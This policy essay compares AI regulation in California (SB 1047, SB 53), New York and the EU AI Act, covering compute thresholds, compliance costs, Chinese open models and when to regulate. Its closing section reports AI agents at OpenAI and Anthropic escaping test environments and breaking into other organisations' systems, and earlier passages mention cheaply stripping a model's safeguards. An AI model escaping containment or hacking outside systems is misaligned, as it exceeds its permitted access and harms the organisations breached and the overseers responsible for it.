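Andreessen Horowitz argued that the thresholds were arbitrary and could change, so start-ups would never know whether they were exempt. Scott Wiener replied that the spending thresholds exempted most of them, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). The bill's text supports him, because although a state agency could revise the compute figure from 2027, the $100 million floor was in the statute and would rise with inflation. A start-up would have faced direct compliance costs only if it had raised enough money to train a frontier model.

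SB 1047 could still have hurt small developers indirectly, by depriving them of free models to build on. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that developers would hold back open models if they were liable for what others did with them, and that university researchers would suffer most. Meta, then the leading American open-weight developer, made much the same objection. Li also criticized the shutdown duty, but supporters could point to the amended definition in response. She and Meta had the stronger argument on liability, because the bill still included the duties about modified versions.

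Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, thought the bill was wrong in principle because it regulated a technology instead of its uses. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and its maker can't control which. Regulating uses works well for a hiring tool, because the state can regulate the employer. But a terrorist with a downloaded model won't comply with rules about use, so the developer may be the last person the law can reach.

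Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill for that reason. With the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, they called it light-touch for risks of this size and noted that it did not require a licence to train or release a model. They were in effect arguing that S is large, while Li and Ng mostly argued about C, and neither side had measured S or C.

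OpenAI said the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*, and wanted Congress to act instead. Scott Wiener replied that the bill covered companies doing business in California wherever they were based, so leaving the state would not help them avoid it. He said he would welcome a federal law but did not expect one soon.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Anthropic offered only guarded support after the August amendments, saying that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. These positions are good evidence against capture but weaker evidence against entrenchment, because a rule that hurts large companies can hurt their future rivals more.

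### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions while ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings, but he did not say that it burdened small firms.

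Newsom was worried about r, the share of the danger that the rule removes, while the start-ups' defenders were worried about C, its cost. Covering small models would have addressed Newsom's concern but imposed the costs that investors feared. The bill exempted some companies to keep costs down, which left their models untested.

Governor Newsom had a point about SB 1047's $100 million floor on training costs. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to cover a dangerous small model, the floor would have excluded the model if it was cheap to train. As computing gets cheaper, the floor would have excluded more models. Newsom's alternative of regulating by risk and use might well have reached more small firms than SB 1047 would have, because many companies use AI in hiring, lending or medicine and very few train frontier models.

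### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to study the risks of frontier models. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, and Scott Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, along those lines. Newsom signed it exactly one year after his veto. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, which was closer to SB 1047, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it nearer to SB 53.

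| Law | Who has the main duties | Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Yes | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as passed (New York, June 2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
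| RAISE Act as renegotiated | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. Smaller companies that cross the compute threshold have lighter duties. The law has no shutdown duty and no compulsory audit, so an open-weight developer can comply about as easily as a closed one.

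SB 53, which Newsom signed, leaves out small models, as SB 1047 did, and also spares well-funded laboratories with little revenue from its heavier duties. His 2024 objection to SB 1047, that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, applies to SB 53 at least as well. One defence of SB 53 is that it mainly requires disclosure, so it promises the public less protection and gives it less false security.

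There are few reliable figures on what companies spend to comply with SB 53. The cost to the leaders is probably low, because the main frontier developers had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks like those the law requires. A newcomer that crosses $500 million in revenue has to build from scratch what its rivals already have, though a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of its revenue. Sacks's complaint that state AI laws were hurting start-ups may be true of other laws, but SB 53 seems unlikely to hurt many of them directly.

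Investors have a better argument about the number of laws. If each of ten states imposed its own version of the $2 million cost, a company could owe $20 million. New York avoided most of this duplication by copying much of California's approach. A federal law that replaced the state laws, as Anthropic's leaked draft would have done, could avoid all of it, but it might also remove stronger state protections.

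### The dispute over Chinese open models

By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, and the argument about entrenchment moved to whether Washington should discourage Americans from using them. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was competitive with leading American models. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, wrote that open-weight models were effectively ungovernable, though he might accept open release at Kimi K3's level of risk. He expected the Trump administration to see Chinese models as a threat and suggested that it would not need to ban them. Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, quotes him saying that officials could warn of possible backdoors and "create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off".

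Sacks replied that the leading closed companies wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Ball had doubted that technology firms seek regulation to shut out competitors, but by then he worked for one of the firms accused of it. Dellinger is suspicious of both men and notes that Sacks reportedly holds stakes in nearly 500 companies with ties to AI.

The websites that dropped small vendors in 2018 acted on legal risk long before anyone was fined, which suggests that Ball was right about the mechanism, whatever his motive. A vague official warning could drive cautious customers back to a few closed suppliers, even with no new law and no proof that the backdoors exist.

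On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, gave a more detailed warning when they published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses them to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought one of them could take six months to replace. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Both could run the models without sending data to China, and the committees accepted that this substantially reduced the risk.

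In their foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They also warn that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which five months earlier was judged too dangerous for general release. Anyone, they add, can strip out the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. SB 1047's duties about modified versions were meant to address this danger, but California would have struggled to punish Zhipu.

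The committees blame much of China's progress on copying. In a 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI, three American security agencies, accuse six Chinese companies of training their models on huge numbers of answers extracted from American models. If that explains the low prices, restrictions would partly protect American developers from unfair competition. Ball did not think copying could explain how good Kimi K3 was, although he had every reason to.

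The chairmen found that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility. In 2024 critics warned that SB 1047 would weaken American open models and leave the field to China. That happened even though SB 1047 never took effect, but the bill might have made it happen sooner.

According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairmen's remedies include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These two would affect competition in opposite ways. The programme would give small companies more models to choose from. But if the ban came first, contractors that now run a free Chinese model might have to buy from the closed companies Sacks was complaining about.

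## The EU AI Act and the charge that its rules came too early

The European Union passed the AI Act, a binding law, in 2024, while American legislators were still debating bills such as SB 1047. Critics say the EU set its rules before anyone knew enough to target them well. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk uses, six days before they were due to start.

### What regulators cannot know

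The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners lack the knowledge to run an economy, because that knowledge is scattered among millions of people who each know their own circumstances. On this view, a legislator in Brussels cannot tell which precaution would prevent the most harm in a hospital's triage software, though the people who build and use it might. The argument is weaker for harm to outsiders, because a company learns from prices what its customers want, but not how much an accident would harm people who aren't its customers.

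Waiting until a technology's effects are clear makes changing it slow and expensive, because factories, habits and jobs depend on it by then. This is the other half of the dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Critics of early rules stress how little anyone can foresee at the start, while supporters stress how hard it is to change anything later. Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes are easy to spot and reverse.

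Legislators who cannot measure a danger have to regulate something else instead. In *Regulating AI*, Pethokoukis and Howell (2024) discuss the old rule that a man with a flag had to walk in front of every car. Bronwyn Howell, who studies technology regulation, says the rule dealt with a danger from runaway horses, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag, so they were unprepared for fast cars when the flag disappeared.

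### From uses to models

In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law that regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on high-risk ones such as hiring, lending and policing, and left most others alone. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and the member states and the European Parliament added duties for such models over the following months.

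In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for these models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France hoped that Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, would become a European rival to OpenAI. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, campaigned against the rules. Mistral argued that the law should regulate uses instead of the underlying technology, and Andrew Ng later made the same argument in California.

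Mistral presented itself as a newcomer that the rules would crush. In February 2024, weeks after the member states approved the final text, it announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the European Parliament felt misled. The deal weakened the claim that lighter rules would keep Europe independent of American companies. It doesn't refute Mistral's argument about newcomers, since a small developer may need a large company's data centres.

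The final compromise kept binding rules but divided models into two classes. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also address large-scale dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission believed at the time that only OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini had exceeded this threshold. Mistral had not, so the threshold may reflect the negotiations as well as the danger.

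### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

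6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 did better than Llama on most standard tests with less than a tenth of the computing.

Better training methods keep widening this gap. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^25 operations to train in December 2023 would take only about 4 × 10^23 in December 2026. Training budgets have also grown, so the threshold now catches models that are no longer near the frontier. It also does not count the computing a model does while answering, which can make the model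 much more capable.

The law's drafters allowed for some of this. The Commission can place a smaller model in the higher class because of its abilities or reach, a developer can argue that a larger model does not belong there, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. This makes the threshold easier to correct than SB 1047's $100 million floor, provided officials notice when it needs correcting. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* indicates roughly how many people are available to do this.

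### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are its oldest part and were the first to have problems. They require these systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but leave technical standards to define how accurate or robust is enough. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply.

A Council of the EU timeline shows that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the law was published. They were due in April 2025, but the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month when companies would have to comply. Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert, attributes the delay to the scale of the task and to disputes over working methods and participation. He also mentions the standards bodies' limited resources and requirements that no existing international work covered.

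In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional measure to save time. If the public consultation on a standard went well, they would skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version.

The EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, had opposed a delay, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. But on 19 November the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* says the high-risk duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, with final dates in case they were never ready. Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and adopted the final dates, which EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists.

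| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes of real people | None | December 2026 |

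### Was the law premature?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union law amending the AI Act, attributes in its recitals "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. That fits part of the definition of a premature rule, because legislators had set a date for compliance before anyone had agreed how to measure it. It does not show that they targeted the wrong dangers. However, the amending law also corrects a poorly targeted definition of "safety component", which could have classed systems as high-risk even if they could not endanger anyone.

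Lobbying also played a part. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in both the high-risk and the general-purpose rules. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* reports that commentators also saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the revision. But the standards had missed their first deadline before the companies' letter, and the companies got a delay of 12 to 16 months for the high-risk rules and none for the general-purpose rules. Lobbying may better explain why the AI Act does not cover machinery directly. The official reason is overlap with existing safety law, which is plausible but also suits the manufacturers.

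The omnibus also tightened some rules, adding the deepfake ban and cutting the grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to three. It therefore looks mostly like an ordinary correction of a premature timetable, with lobbying affecting how far the correction went. But companies that prepared on time spent money that their competitors can now put off spending, and people unfairly rejected by hiring software must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

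### What the AI Act costs small firms

The best-known cost estimates come from a 2021 study that the Brussels think tank CEPS helped write for the Commission. It put the yearly cost of compliance for one high-risk system at about €29,000, or 17% of an assumed development cost of €170,000. A company without a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing and testing its products, would pay up to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to run it.

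The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, used these figures to predict that the AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost a fifth. It also calculated that a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay €400,000, or 40% of its profit at a 10% margin.

CEPS replied that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the study expected to be 5–15% of the total, and only to companies that had not already taken any of the required precautions. If one system in ten is high-risk, the €31 billion falls to about €3 billion. The objection is sound, although CEPS was defending its own work. The Center's example of the small firm is more convincing, because a quality system is largely a fixed cost. Neither side counted products that companies would never launch because of the Act, or the cost of the general-purpose rules, which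 did not exist yet.

The omnibus reduces this burden. According to its recitals, only the smallest firms could previously use a simplified quality system, and now all small and medium-sized firms can. Companies that have just outgrown that category also get some relief, so that growth does not suddenly expose them to the rules for large enterprises, though those rules will still apply if they keep growing.

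Penalties could burden small model developers more than large ones. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 million could therefore be fined up to 30% of its turnover. The Commission need not impose the maximum, but investors have to consider it.

Developers who release a model under a free and open licence, and publish its weights and architecture, are exempt from most of the documentation duties. They must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training content. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, so it would not cover the largest Llama 3.1 model. Below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act is less strict on open models than SB 1047 would have been. Developers of the strongest open models still face a similar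 problem, because they must reduce risks from copies they no longer control.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Almost every start-up that adapts an existing model falls far below it. Anyone who uses little compute to strip out a model's safeguards also falls far below it, which is another example of how compute can be a poor measure of danger.

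### The case for waiting

Dickinson (2026), a law professor, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators should mostly leave AI to the courts and to existing law on negligence, contracts, fraud and crime. He finds that, from the printing press to ChatGPT, people have admired each new technology, then feared it, then legislated. He argues that judges don't have to predict harm, because they rule on harm that has already happened, and that their principles carry over to the next technology. He also argues that a law written for one technology ages quickly and tends to protect incumbents. He cites a Mississippi law that makes social networks verify their users' ages. The small network Bluesky withdrew from the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

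In his draft *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), the policy analyst Adam Thierer adds that early rules can restrict harmless products and still miss harms nobody predicted. He cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte that found 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated.

Courts work best when a victim can identify the culprit and the culprit can pay. If a company worth €20 billion causes €100 billion of damage, it can pay at most a fifth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. This problem seldom arises with defamation and deepfakes, which are among Dickinson's examples. Thierer accepts strict precaution for some catastrophic or irreversible harms, which brings him close to Taleb's distinction between local harm and ruin. Howell took comfort from a Stanford count of only 123 AI incidents in 2023, but the number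 of small accidents is a poor guide to the chance of a huge one.

### What waiting costs

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) reply that relying on old laws creates problems that grow over time. They compare it to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. The United States never passed rules for the data, cloud computing and search markets that AI companies now build on, so a law about frontier models alone would leave much of the problem in place.

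A government without a suitable statute may intervene anyway. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Companies cannot plan for such orders, and the public cannot easily check them. This is a serious problem for the argument that delaying regulation gives companies more freedom.

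In their essay for The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser concede that early rules often target the wrong risks. When steam trains were new, officials worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. But the two professors say legislators get more than one chance, and they point out that doing nothing is also a decision. Deloitte's figure suggests that legislators revise rules less often than the professors would like. The EU did amend the AI Act within two years of its entry into force, although postponing a duty is easier than adding one that companies oppose.

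Legislators can also allow for what they do not yet know. They can stage a law, so that disclosure comes first and stricter duties follow, or give it an expiry date, so that its supporters have to justify it again. An expiry date also helps the rule's opponents, who need only block its renewal. The Commission proposed another form of staging, in which the high-risk duties would start when standards were ready. This would have prevented a second premature deadline, but companies supply many of the experts who write the standards, and a slow committee could have given those companies extra months before the duties applied.

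### Amodei's argument about timing

In an essay of June 2026, Dario Amodei takes an unusual position: he accepts the charge of prematurity for 2023 and 2024 but rejects it for the period that followed. He cites both Hayek and Collingridge. In those two years, he writes, it was clear that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or escape control, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law would probably have created useless paperwork and missed the largest risks.

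His evidence comes from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. The company found that if it set requirements for future models in advance, those that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were left out. Anthropic could rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature could have rewritten a law. He therefore defends transparency laws such as SB 53 as the right first step, because disclosure produces the evidence needed to target later rules.

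By mid-2026 he thought the evidence had arrived, above all in the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Mythos Preview. He now wants outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models. He still opposes the harsher measures that even more powerful systems might need, because he thinks it is too soon to design them.

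This argument is better than a general preference for early or late rules because he specifies what knowledge was missing and when it arrived. But his proposal also relies on a compute threshold and a fixed list of dangers, so it could age in the way he describes. The EU's list for systemic-risk models already included three of his four dangers. In that respect, the EU chose its targets well two years before he thought anyone could. It did this by keeping the legal duty general and putting the details in a code of practice, which is easier to revise than a statute.

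### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists powers to demand information, evaluate a model, require safety measures, impose fines and have a model withdrawn. The office prefers to start with technical discussions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI.

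They soon faced a test. During 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

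The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers think it therefore does not cover the incidents, which happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the incidents are stronger evidence than the late standards that the rule was badly aimed. The drafters borrowed from product-safety law, which mostly protects people from goods on sale, but an AI agent can do harm before anyone sells it. Waiting would not obviously have produced a better result, since ordinary hacking laws usually require a person who meant to break in.
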